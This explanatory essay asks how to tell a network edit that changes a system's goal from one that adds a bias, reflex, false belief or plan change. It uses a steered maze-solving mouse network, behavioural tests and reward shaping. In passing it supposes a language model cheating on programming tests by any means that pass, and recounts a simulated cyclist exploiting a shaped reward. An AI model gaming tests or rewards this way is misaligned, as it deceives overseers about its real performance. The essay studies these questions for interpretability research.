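# Distinguishing an Edit to a Goal from an Edit to a Bias or Reflex

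## What goals, biases and reflexes are, and how they can be edited

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Training on examples, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern this arithmetic. Researchers can change some of these numbers after training, and the network's behaviour often changes too. Physiologists do much the same to an animal when they cut a nerve or stimulate a patch of brain. In either case, someone then has to work out whether the altered system is pursuing a new goal or has only acquired a bias in its movements that happens to take it somewhere new.

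Suppose a network steers a simulated mouse through mazes, and training has made it good at reaching a piece of cheese. Using a technique from *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), a researcher overwrites a few numbers inside the network while it runs, and the mouse starts going to the top right corner instead. One observer says the mouse's goal has changed from the cheese to the corner. A second observer thinks the edit only gave the mouse a tendency to move up and to the right, which would be enough to bring it to that corner in the mazes tried so far. Both accounts fit every run they have watched.

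### Goals, biases, reflexes and habits

A goal, in the sense used here, is an outcome that a system chooses its actions to bring about, so its actions change when the means to that outcome change. For example, a commuter whose train doesn't come takes the bus, and if the bus doesn't come either, she walks to the same destination. A system may represent the outcome explicitly, as the commuter presumably does, or it may work in a way that keeps the outcome fixed without representing it.

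An action bias is a tilt toward certain actions, directions or words, regardless of what they lead to. A supermarket trolley with a bad wheel pulls left in every aisle, whatever is on the left. A region bias is a tilt toward or away from an area, regardless of what the area contains or whether the way there is open. A wasp in a room will often press against the bright window while the door behind it stands open. Region biases are easier to mistake for goals than action biases are, because the direction of movement changes with position. The wasp flies left or right depending on where the window is, but it doesn't take obstacles into account.

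A reflex is a response that a cue triggers and that does not adjust to its result. In *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890, William James (1918) gives the example of a cinder in the eye, which makes the lids shut and tears flow without any decision. A habit is a reflex acquired by repetition, such as reaching for the light switch on entering a room during a power cut. James observed that acts that began under conscious control, such as buttoning and playing the piano, can run while the mind is on other things. Animal psychologists use their own experiments to distinguish habits from actions aimed at a result.

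Asking whether behaviour is useful doesn't pick out goals, because reflexes are useful too. James gives three examples. A man blinks when a cinder gets in his eye, throws out his hands to break his fall when he stumbles, and runs for the train when he hears the conductor call "All aboard!" The blink is a reflex, the run is voluntary, and the outstretched hands are somewhere in between. All three suit the circumstances equally well, and James concedes that an outside observer might be unable to tell which of them involved a decision.

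James's test is what happens when something gets in the way. Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever, even though a short path round its edge would bring them to the metal. Romeo moves toward Juliet just as directly when nothing stops him, but if a wall separates them, he soon finds a way over or round it. The filings follow a fixed path, and whether it reaches the magnet is an accident, whereas for Romeo "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely." In James's second example, air bubbles rising through water stay trapped under an upturned jar, but a frog that runs short of breath there explores, swims back down and comes out under the rim.

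In these terms the second observer thinks the edited mouse is a filing and the first thinks it is Romeo.

The test is less clear-cut than the Romeo example suggests, as another of James's examples shows. A headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes the acid off with its right foot. If that foot is cut off, the stump may wave uselessly, but many frogs then pause and wipe with the left foot. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes took this as evidence of purpose in the spinal cord, arguing that a mere mechanism would not switch feet, just as pulling one trigger of a double-barrelled shotgun never fires the other barrel. But the cord may instead hold two wiping reflexes, with continued irritation setting off the second. A single change of means is therefore weak evidence of a goal. A system that copes with many different obstacles, including ones it has never met, is much harder to explain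 as a set of reflexes.

### Plasticity and persistence

Philosophers of biology later turned this contrast into two criteria. A system shows plasticity if it reaches an end by many routes and from many starting points. It shows persistence if it recovers when something pushes it off course or blocks its way. *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* (Kodaj, 2023) illustrates both using a rat in a maze with food at the centre. The rat reaches the food from any entrance, and if an experimenter closes a passage, it finds another or climbs over the barrier. A rat that reached the food from only one entrance, and scratched its ear at all the others, would not be seeking the food.

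The idea was already current by the 1940s. The biologist E. S. Russell, whose rules for goal-directed behaviour appear in the Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, wrote that "the end-state is more constant than the method of reaching it." Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, trace how philosophers used the idea. In 1950, Sommerhoff required a goal-directed system to modify its behaviour with respect to its target. In 1953, Braithwaite made plasticity the distinguishing mark. Ernest Nagel, in work that ran into the 1970s, used both plasticity and persistence, and added a requirement about how the system's parts respond to one another. As Suppes (2012) recounts in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel argued that the knee jerk is controlled by an inner program but isn't goal-directed, because it lacks persistence. If the shin is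 held down, no other movement replaces the kick.

Lee and McShea turned the two criteria into measurements. They measure persistence by how much more likely than chance a thing is to move toward the goal after a disturbance, and plasticity by how much longer its path grows, compared with a straight path, as it starts further from the goal. They applied both measures to bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and to a person following a heat gradient, and concluded that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components.

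These measures are difficult to apply to the mouse, however, because "persistence is bias with respect to the goal," as Lee and McShea put it. Every other square of the maze lies below the top right corner, to the left of it, or both. In open ground, a mouse with only a tendency to move up and to the right would therefore do much better than chance from almost any starting square, and it would score as persistent. Lee and McShea are clear that their numbers alone cannot establish whether a system is goal-directed. The numbers measure how strongly something moves toward a place once other evidence has shown that the place is its goal.

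The criteria themselves have the same problem. In the standard counterexample, a ball released anywhere on the rim of a bowl ends up at the bottom, and it goes back there if nudged. The ball seems both plastic and persistent, but hardly anyone believes it has a goal.

Nagel answered that the ball is too simple. He argued that the governing variables in a goal-directed system must be independent of one another, except where the system itself ties them together. His example was a steam engine with a governor, a pair of spinning arms that cut the steam when the engine runs too fast. If the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, whereas physical law alone links the push on a ball to the force that returns it. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* considers five readings of this condition and finds that each fails. If two independent variables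 are enough, a pendulum on a rubber band that stretches with the temperature has a goal. If the condition requires two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies, since gravity and magnetism both pull it back. If the restoring forces must also coordinate, the condition excludes the kidneys and muscles that keep the blood at about 90 per cent water, which was supposed to be a model case. Bedau's objections are thorough, and Nagel's condition probably can't be repaired.

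Kodaj's shorter reply is that the ball was never persistent. If we fix barriers to the inside of the bowl, so that it resembles a maze, the ball gets stuck on the way down. This is the better answer for an experimenter, because it describes something one can do to a mouse or a network. The choice of barrier matters, though. A ball that meets a slanting barrier will slide along it to the bottom, and a mouse that merely tends to move in one direction will get past it too. To stop the ball, the barrier must be one it could pass only by first going uphill, away from the bottom. James's frog got past this kind of barrier when it swam down to reach the air.

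Okasha (2022) argues in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that even that may not be enough. Portia spiders hunt by making long detours round obstacles, losing sight of the prey on the way, and they seem to scan the terrain and plan the route first. Experiments showed that they follow a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of view, which happens to produce a good route in ordinary surroundings. Okasha also discusses a salmon whose home stream has dried up. It is presumably still heading for the stream, but there is no pattern of successful arrivals to show this. He concludes that behaviour is far from enough to determine the goal, and that the most promising common feature of goal-directed processes is an internal state that represents the end and helps to produce the behaviour. For instance, a system might compare its actual state with the represented one and act to bring the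 two together.

Research on AI makes a similar distinction. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* separates a behavioural account, in which we ascribe goals to an agent to predict what it will do, from a mechanistic one, which concerns how the agent represents and uses a goal. The mechanistic question is very hard to investigate in a living spider, but in an artificial network a researcher can inspect every number, change any of them, and run the same situation again.

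### Reading and editing a network

A network that acts has a policy, a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action $a$ in each situation $s$. At some junction, the mouse's policy might give 70 per cent to going right, 20 per cent to going up and 10 per cent to going down. A language model also has a policy, in which the situation is the text so far and the actions are the possible next words or pieces of words. A policy describes behaviour, and networks with different goals can behave the same way. For example, a mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that seeks a corner will have the same policy in any maze where the cheese is in that corner.

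Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes a particular input. Weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Giving the mouse's network a new maze therefore changes its activations but not its weights. If anything in the network represents where the cheese is at a given moment, it will be some pattern in the activations.

To look for such a pattern, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads a piece of information from the activations. A simple probe computes $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list of weights the probe learns, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers record $h$ for many mazes, half with the cheese on the left and half with it on the right, fit $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ separates the two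 groups, and then test the probe on new mazes. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers need to make an edit.

The most direct edit overwrites activations. As the network runs, the researcher replaces some activations with values chosen by hand or copied from a run on a different input. The weights don't change, so the effect lasts only as long as the researcher keeps intervening.

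A gentler method adds a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts the activations instead of replacing them: $h' = h + \alpha v$. Researchers often compute $v$ by running the network on two sets of inputs that differ in one respect, such as polite and rude letters, averaging the activations over each set, and subtracting one average from the other. The multiplier $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift, and a negative value reverses it. Steering can produce more than a bias, even though the researcher adds the same vector whatever the input, because later layers process the shifted activations. If those layers use the shifted direction as the location of a target, the same vector can produce a different movement in every maze.

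The third method is further training. The researcher gives the network new examples or rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to improve its score. The change remains after training stops, but the researcher chooses only the examples and the scoring, and has little control over what changes inside the network. If every training maze rewards the mouse for reaching the top right corner, the network can get a perfect score by acquiring the corner as a goal or, if the mazes are open enough, by acquiring a bias toward moving up and right.

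The method of editing therefore doesn't show which kind of edit was made, because any of the three methods could produce a bias, a reflex or retargeting, in which a system uses its existing abilities to pursue a different outcome. Both observers of the mouse also overlooked two possibilities. A belief edit changes where the system takes things to be but not the outcome it pursues. The edited mouse may still be after the cheese but be mistaken about where it is. A plan edit changes only the steps the system intends to take. A mouse with an altered plan would pass through the corner on its way to the cheese.

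### What depends on the answer

If the first observer is right, she can predict the mouse's route through any new maze it is able to solve, because its target is the corner and it already knows how to find its way through mazes. The second observer can predict only that the mouse will move up and to the right more often, and that where it ends up will depend on where the walls are.

More runs of the same kind won't show which of the two accounts is right. Kodaj discusses an old objection that raises the same problem. A rat always touches its food with its snout before eating, so any behaviour that is plastic and persistent toward eating is equally so toward touching. He answers that when two ends are really distinct, we can engineer a situation in which one occurs without the other. The observers need a maze that separates the corner from the lean in this way.

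Some philosophers doubt that there is a fact about whether a system has a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines both the behavioural and the mechanistic approach to AI systems and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Bedau objects to a cruder, related view, that whether a system has a goal depends on people's interest in where it ends up. He argues that caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl does not give the marble a goal. The sceptics may be right that no instrument will ever show whether a system has a goal. But the two observers who disagree about the mouse can still make progress, because they expect it to move differently in a well-chosen maze and at most one of their predictions will be correct.

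The same difference has practical consequences for language models. Suppose a developer adds a steering vector meant to make a model more honest. The effect should carry over to cases where honesty requires unfamiliar words or an awkward silence if the vector has changed what the model pursues, but it will not if the vector has only made phrases like "to be frank" more frequent. The difference matters just as much when the aim is to remove a behaviour. A developer who finds a model cheating on programming tests in one particular way can train that behaviour out, which probably solves the problem if it was a habit. If the model was pursuing a pass mark by whatever means worked, the developer has blocked only one method and should expect the model to look for others.

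## Writing down what each kind of edit predicts

Both observers of the mouse can explain almost any single run after watching it. If the mouse misses the corner, the first can call it a slip and the second can say the walls caused it. To make progress, they have to write down before the next run how probable each route would be under each explanation. The explanations should include a new goal, a false belief, a new plan, a bias, a reflex, and an edit that only damaged the mouse's ability to find its way.

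All six hypotheses can start from the same formula for the policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/T}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is how much action $a$ is worth in situation $s$ for reaching the goal, including its later consequences, and $T$ sets how random the choice is. When $T$ is close to zero, the system nearly always takes the best action, and when $T$ is large, it chooses almost at random. Only the gaps between the $Q$s matter, because adding the same number to all of them multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this a Boltzmann-rational policy, and many researchers call it a softmax policy. The formula assumes very little about a network's internals, because a network can fit it without storing $Q$ anywhere.

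### Six hypotheses in one notation

A goal edit replaces $Q_{\text{cheese}}$ with $Q_{\text{corner}}$ and changes nothing else. The new $Q$ still depends on the walls, so it changes whenever the maze does.

That last condition is easy to overlook. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways of arriving at a value. A planning system calculates the value from a model of its surroundings, so it can respond to a new wall or shortcut as soon as it knows about the change. A habitual system looks up the average reward an action has earned in the past, so after a change its values stay out of date until it has experienced the new conditions. A mouse that relied on stored values could therefore fail in a new maze whatever its goal was.

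People tend to overlook habit when they predict what an agent will do. Gershman and colleagues showed 264 adults an agent repeatedly walking the same route between work and home. They then opened a shortcut and asked which path the agent would take. 94 per cent predicted the shortcut after two repetitions, and 86 per cent did after eight. Yet earlier research on virtual mazes suggests that after nine repetitions most people miss half of the shortcuts that open up.

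A belief edit keeps $Q_{\text{cheese}}$ but changes $\hat{s}$, the situation the mouse believes it is in, so the mouse computes $Q_{\text{cheese}}(\hat{s}, a)$.

A plan edit inserts a stopping point. The mouse acts on $Q_{\text{corner}}$ until it reaches the corner and on $Q_{\text{cheese}}$ from then on. On the way to the corner, it behaves as it would under a goal edit.

An action bias adds $b(a)$ to the exponent, giving $Q_{\text{cheese}}(s,a)/T + b(a)$, where $b(a)$ is the same in every situation. A region bias adds an amount that also depends on where the mouse is, but not on the walls. Both leave the old goal in the formula, so moving the cheese should still change the mouse's behavior, whereas a mouse with a complete goal edit would ignore the cheese. If the cheese is on the left and gives the leftward move a lead of 3 in the exponent, and the bias adds 3 to the rightward move, the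 mouse goes left and right with equal probability, 0.476 each.

A reflex adds $b(a)$ only when a particular cue is present, such as a wall directly ahead.

General impairment adds no direction. It either raises $T$ or makes the system choose at random on some fraction $\xi$ of its moves. In the second case, with four moves available, the policy becomes $(1-\xi)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \xi/4$. The old target remains the most likely one, but the mouse reaches it less often. This hypothesis belongs on the list because an edit that stops a mouse from finding cheese will leave it wandering, and in some mazes a wandering mouse tends to end up in a corner.

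Psychologists already fit several of these terms to human choices. In *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment* (Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues, 2012), 47 adults learned by trial and error how to respond to each of four abstract pictures. The correct response was to press a button for two pictures and to hold back for the other two. In each pair, participants could win a pound on one picture and lose a pound on the other. They were much better at learning to press for a reward and to hold back to avoid a loss than at learning to hold back for a reward or press to avoid a loss.

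The fullest of the six models that Guitart-Masip and colleagues tested contains a learned $Q$, a random fraction $\xi$, a constant $b$ that favours pressing on every trial, and a term that grows with the value of the picture itself. The constant is an action bias. The picture term works like a reflex, since a picture that promises money pushes people toward pressing even when pressing loses them the money. *Acute stress selectively impairs learning to act*, which uses a similar model, describes such terms as biases in choosing an action "that do not affect beliefs" about which action is better. Guitart-Masip and colleagues fitted all six models to the same choices and penalised the more complicated ones. Anyone comparing accounts of an edited network could do the same.

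A steering vector trained for a language model is an unusually clear case of an added bias. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) describes a vector found by reward-based training and added at the last layer of the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. No later layer processes the vector, so it acts almost directly on the scores of the possible next words. It closed more than half the accuracy gap between the original model and a fully trained one. Its main effect was to make the model more likely to begin its answer with the word "To". When the researchers added "To" to the end of each prompt and ran the original model without the vector, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Someone who saw only the test scores might have concluded that the vector made the model try harder to get the right answer.

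The vector was the same at every word, but it mostly affected the first. The formula shows how this can happen. Adding 3 to the exponent of one of two evenly matched options raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.95. If the option was trailing by 10, the same addition raises its probability from about 0.00005 to 0.0009, a change too small to notice. A constant bias can therefore look like a response to particular situations, because its effect is noticeable only where the choice was already close.

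Something similar may happen in mice. Berthet and Lansner (2014), in *Optogenetic Stimulation in a Computational Model of the Basal Ganglia*, discuss experiments in which light activated selected neurons in the striatum, a part of the brain involved in choosing actions. The light shifted the animals' choices between two options by an amount that depended on which rewards they had recently received. A constant bias added to learned values would produce this pattern, but other mechanisms could too.

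### A wall between the mouse and its target

Suppose the mouse can move up, down, left or right, and the target is four squares to its right on open ground. Suppose also that the exponent for the favoured move is 3 higher than for each of the others. The favoured move then has probability $e^3/(e^3+3) = 0.870$, and each other move has probability $1/(e^3+3) = 0.043$.

A mouse that seeks the target and a mouse that only has a bias to the right both favour the move to the right at every step, so both go directly to the target with probability $0.870^4 = 0.573$. Observing a hundred direct runs wouldn't help us tell them apart. The runs that go astray help a little, because a seeker that slips upward tends to come back down, whereas a biased mouse carries on along the wrong row.

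Now suppose a solid block of wall stands between the mouse and the target. The block is three squares wide, rises one square above their row and extends a long way below it. The shortest route is now two steps up, four to the right and two down. The seeker favours the correct move at all eight steps and takes this route with probability $0.870^8 = 0.33$. The biased mouse favours only the four steps to the right and makes each of the other four with probability $0.043$, so it takes the route with probability $0.870^4 \times 0.043^4$, or about 2 in a million.

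The completed detour is therefore $e^{12}$, or about 160,000, times as probable for the seeker as for the biased mouse. That figure relies on the example's simplification that the best move has the same lead over every alternative. If $Q$ counts the steps still to go, a wrong move adds two steps, one out and one back, but bumping into the wall adds only one. The lead over bumping is then 1.5 instead of 3. This lowers the seeker's probability of completing the detour to about 0.14, which is still about 70,000 times the biased mouse's.

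A failed detour is much weaker evidence. Even with the simpler figures, a seeker misses this exact route two times out of three, so one failure is only slight evidence against a seeker. Ten failures in a row would be stronger evidence, because a seeker would produce them only about 2 per cent of the time.

More time doesn't help the biased mouse reach the target in this maze. It may eventually drift over the top of the block, but it will then keep moving right, past the target. If the target were against the right-hand edge, the edge would stop the mouse in the correct column, and it could drift onto the target by chance. A goal would be hardest to tell from a bias up and to the right if the target were in the top right corner, because two edges would hold the mouse there.

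A mouse that always tries to reduce its straight-line distance to the target has a region bias, which explains its behavior on open ground as well as a goal does. At the block, however, the first step up increases the distance from 4 squares to 4.12, and the second increases it to 4.47. The mouse takes neither step except by accident, so it presses against the wall as James's iron filings press against the card. Even with a lead of 3 for each of the other six moves, its chance of completing the detour would be about 0.0008. We can distinguish this mouse from one biased to the right by starting both on the far side of the target, where the mouse with the region bias turns back to the left and the one biased to the right walks away.

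A reflex is harder to rule out. A mouse that kept its right side against the nearest wall would go up two squares, right four and down two, and would reach the target. One completed detour therefore nearly rules out a bias, but it is only weak evidence against this reflex. However, the wall-follower would keep walking after it reached the target. It would also take the long way round if someone turned the block upside down so that the shorter route went underneath. Actual detour experiments vary the obstacles for this reason.

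Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned comparisons like these into a general method. They moved a triangle around a grid containing four coloured balloons, then calculated how probable its path was under two accounts. On the "agent" account, the triangle heads for one of the balloons with occasional mistakes. On the "device" account, its next move depends only on what is in the square ahead and which way it last moved. Each account's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the path, so a lower penalty means a better fit. For a straight run to a balloon, the penalty was 11.3 for the agent account and 18.2 for the device account, odds of about 900 to 1 in favour of the agent. For running in circles, the penalties were 37.5 for the agent account and 18.0 for the device account. The agent account can fit better even when the route is poor, as it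 did when the triangle took 66 steps to a balloon that it could have reached in 36.

Two of their other results show that leaving a hypothesis off the list can lead to the wrong conclusion. In one run, the triangle set off for one balloon and then switched to another. An agent account with a single fixed goal scored 92.1, worse than the device account's 64.5 (lower is better), but an agent account that allowed the goal to change scored 30.3. Anyone who edits a network partway through a run and tests for only one goal could wrongly favor the device account in the same way.

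In the other run, the triangle moved at random for 100 steps. The method gave a 92 per cent probability that it was a device, with penalties of 141.6 for the device and 144.1 for the agent. But an account on which each of the four moves is always equally likely would have had a lower penalty than either, at 138.6. The method didn't include that account, so it favoured the better of two bad explanations. General impairment belongs on the list for the same reason.

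### Arriving and finding nothing

Putting a wall in the mouse's path doesn't distinguish a goal edit from a belief edit, because a mouse that wrongly believes the cheese is in the corner will get around obstacles just as well as a mouse that wants to reach the corner.

The two are hard to separate because choices depend on beliefs and values together. In the simplest case, the pull of a place is the probability the mouse assigns to finding cheese there, multiplied by what the cheese is worth. A place where the mouse expects cheese worth 10 with probability 0.3 has the same pull as a place where it is certain of finding cheese worth 3.

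In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built this trade-off into a softmax model and used it to interpret people's walks to restaurants. One walker takes a long route to a vegetarian café. She may be avoiding a doughnut shop that would tempt her, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the noodle shop was closed. The model's estimates of belief and preference depend on each other. Her path is good evidence that she likes noodles if she was confident that the noodle shop was open, but it is no evidence about noodles if she thought the shop was closed.

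A system's behavior on arrival can break the tie. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a hungry student who leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and round a building to a second parking spot, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Sixteen people who watched an animation of this judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find a Mexican truck round the corner, though no Mexican truck appears in the scene. If he had stayed at the second spot, the viewers would have had no reason to think he was mistaken about anything.

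Biologists have made a comparable edit to desert ants, which judge distance by their strides. In one experiment, ants learned to visit a feeder 10 metres from their nest. At the feeder, the researchers fitted some of the ants with stilts. These ants walked about 15 metres on the way home, then turned and searched back and forth for the entrance. The stilts had changed where the ants thought the nest was. If the stilts had instead given the ants a goal of reaching the 15-metre mark, they would have had no reason to search when they got there.

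The arrival test lets the edited mouse reach the corner when no cheese is there. The mouse should stay if it wants the corner, and leave to look elsewhere if it expected cheese.

Activation edits complicate this test. If the researcher keeps overwriting the activations after the mouse arrives, the mouse can't correct a mistaken belief that the cheese is there, so it may stay in the empty corner. If the researcher stops overwriting them, a new goal disappears along with the edit, so the mouse may go back to the cheese even if the edit had changed its goal. A better version of the test keeps the edit in place and puts real cheese beside the route. A mouse that still wants cheese has a reason to stop for it, provided the edit hasn't also kept it from noticing the cheese, whereas a mouse that wants the corner should walk past.

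With a network, researchers can also try to read the belief directly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to decode a map of a grid world from the activations of the language model GPT-OSS-20B, then checked whether the model's moves made sense on that map. A model can miss its goal on the real grid and still act sensibly given where it believes things are. But *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that, in its grid world, changes in whether the model's stated beliefs were correct explained only a small fraction of the changes in its actions. A decoded map is therefore evidence that an edit changed a belief only if the model's behaviour follows the map.

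### Changing a reward without changing the goal

Further training often works by changing the reward, but a different reward doesn't always produce a different goal. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out when the goal stays the same.

Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) explains the result using a bicycle on a row of places that leads to a goal. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal gains 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for every move toward the goal. A move forward now gains 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so each trip forward and back gains 1 point, and the bicycle scores highest by never arriving. Klassen quotes a case where this happened in practice. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving toward a goal without penalising it for driving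 away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

The remedy is to charge 3 for each move back. Going back and forth then costs 2, just as it did before the designer interfered. More generally, the designer gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

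where $\gamma$ is the discount, a number up to 1 by which the system multiplies rewards for each step of delay. This is potential-based reward shaping. Along any path the potentials of the places in between cancel, because each is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. What remains is the potential of the starting point, which is the same whichever action the system takes first, and a final term that fades to nothing over a long discounted run. (Without discounting, the potential must be zero where the run ends.) The worth of every action therefore changes by the same amount:

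$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

The best action stays the same. A system that chooses with some randomness, using the softmax formula, also keeps exactly the same probabilities, because the factor $e^{-\Phi(s)/T}$ cancels from the numerator and denominator.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on a learner as changing its initial estimates of $Q$. Shaping is therefore closer to a hint about where to look than to a new goal. Ng and colleagues also showed that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve optimal behavior in every environment. Inferring a reward from behavior is ambiguous too, since *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that two rewards can differ by shaping, among other ways, and still produce the same softmax policy.

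Suppose a developer rewards the mouse for each step toward the corner and penalizes it equally for each step away, with no discounting and with every run ending at the cheese. The training records will show many rewards for approaching the corner, but the best policy will still be to go to the cheese. This guarantee applies to a system that has finished learning, and a half-trained network may well head for the corner for a while. If the developer rewards approaching without penalizing leaving, the best policy may be to circle near the corner indefinitely. Anyone predicting the effect of a changed reward has to work out which policy is now best before claiming that the goal has changed.

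The table gives an observation that separates each pair of hypotheses, with the mouse heading for an empty corner after the edit.

| Pair | Observation that separates them |
|---|---|
| Goal edit and belief edit | In the empty corner, a mouse with a new goal stays and a mouse with a false belief leaves to look for cheese. |
| Goal edit and plan edit | After reaching the corner, a mouse with a new plan continues to the cheese and a mouse with a new goal stays. |
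| Goal edit and bias | When the only route begins by leading away from the corner, a mouse with a new goal takes it and a biased mouse presses against the wall. |
| Goal edit and reflex | When the cue is missing, a mouse with a new goal still goes to the corner and a mouse with a reflex doesn't. |
| Goal edit and impairment | In mazes that don't funnel wanderers there, only a mouse with a new goal reaches the corner more often than chance. |
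| Belief edit and plan edit | On leaving the corner, a mouse with a new plan heads straight for the cheese and a mouse with a false belief has to search. |
| Belief edit and bias | A mouse with a false belief goes round a wall to the supposed cheese and a biased mouse doesn't. |
| Belief edit and reflex | When the cue is missing, a mouse with a false belief still goes where it takes the cheese to be. |
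| Belief edit and impairment | A false belief produces good routes to the wrong place, and impairment produces poor routes toward the right one. |
| Plan edit and bias | After the corner, a mouse with a new plan turns toward the cheese and a biased mouse keeps pushing the same way. |
| Plan edit and reflex | When the route to the corner changes, a mouse with a new plan changes its moves and a mouse with a reflex repeats the same move at the cue. |
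| Plan edit and impairment | A new plan takes the mouse through the corner in maze after maze, and impairment scatters its detours. |
| Bias and reflex | Removing the cue abolishes a reflex and leaves a bias in place. |
| Bias and impairment | Errors from a bias lean toward one direction or area, and errors from impairment scatter. |
| Reflex and impairment | Errors from a reflex cluster where the cue appears, and errors from impairment occur everywhere. |

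## Making the edit and measuring how far the target moves

The mouse in the maze comes from a 2023 experiment in which Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues overwrote a single number in its network and found that the mouse often walked to a square they had chosen. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, they concluded that they had steered "which goals the policy pursued." The idea that researchers can edit a network's goal, and not just its behaviour, comes in large part from this result. Whether the experiment is rightly described as editing a goal depends on what the team changed and what their measurements could detect.

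### The network before the edit

Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network for an earlier project. At each step, it receives a picture of the whole maze and moves the mouse up, down, left or right, or leaves it in place. It has no memory of earlier steps. The mouse starts in the bottom left corner. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, and when the mouse reached it, the network received a reward and the run ended.

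Mini's team then put the cheese anywhere in the maze. They studied about 5,200 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the top right corner split at a junction, which they called the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes. In many of the others it went to the corner, where the cheese used to be, and in a few it settled somewhere else.

The team could predict with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, using three distances: the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, the straight-line distance between those two squares, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. The further away the cheese was, the more often the mouse ignored it.

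A mouse that only compared routes would ignore the straight-line distance to the cheese, which takes no account of walls. If that distance does affect the choice, part of the cheese's pull works like a region bias. The evidence for this is thin, because route length and straight-line distance are highly correlated (0.886) and leaving out the straight-line distance to the cheese lowers the accuracy only to 81.7 per cent. Still, it seems clear that the unedited mouse already had at least two pulls on it, so an edit could work by changing the balance between them.

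### Overwriting one number

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly maps the maze. Together the channels hold 32,768 numbers. The team looked through the channels while moving the cheese and found eleven in which a patch of high values moved with it. In channel 55, for example, the value was usually about 0.6 at the cheese and about −0.2 elsewhere.

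The team tested whether these patterns affect behaviour by resampling the channels. They ran the network on one maze but replaced the eleven channels' values with those from another maze with different walls. If the channels affect behaviour only by carrying the cheese's location, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and should mislead the mouse when it isn't. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in different places, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

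So the channels influence the mouse mainly through the cheese's location. Judging by the 11 per cent, they also seem to carry a little information about something else.

The difference was smaller when averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. The swap shifted the action probabilities by 1.26 per cent when the other maze's cheese was in a random place and by 0.88 per cent when it was in the same place. The average probably understates the effect, because most squares lie in corridors where the mouse has only one sensible way to go. When the team repeated the swap with eleven other channels picked at random, the shifts were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent, so the location of the other maze's cheese made almost no difference.

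The team picked a square, found the matching position in channel 55, set that one activation to +5.5 at every step, and let the network finish its computation as usual. They chose 5.5 by trying different values on a single maze. In some mazes the mouse walked past the real cheese to the chosen square, but in others its most likely route didn't change. A second version of the edit set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0.

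### What a score of 0.695 means

To measure the effect, the team took each open square in turn as the target, made the matching edit, and calculated how strongly the mouse favoured the route there. Multiplying the probabilities of the correct moves gives the chance of walking the whole route without a mistake. That product shrinks as routes get longer, however, so it can't fairly compare a near square with a far one. The team therefore took the geometric mean of the probabilities, which they called the normalised path probability:

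$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps in the shortest route, $s_i$ is the mouse's position at step $i$, and $a_i$ is the move that continues along the route. If the probabilities of three correct moves are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, their product is 0.243, and its cube root is 0.62.

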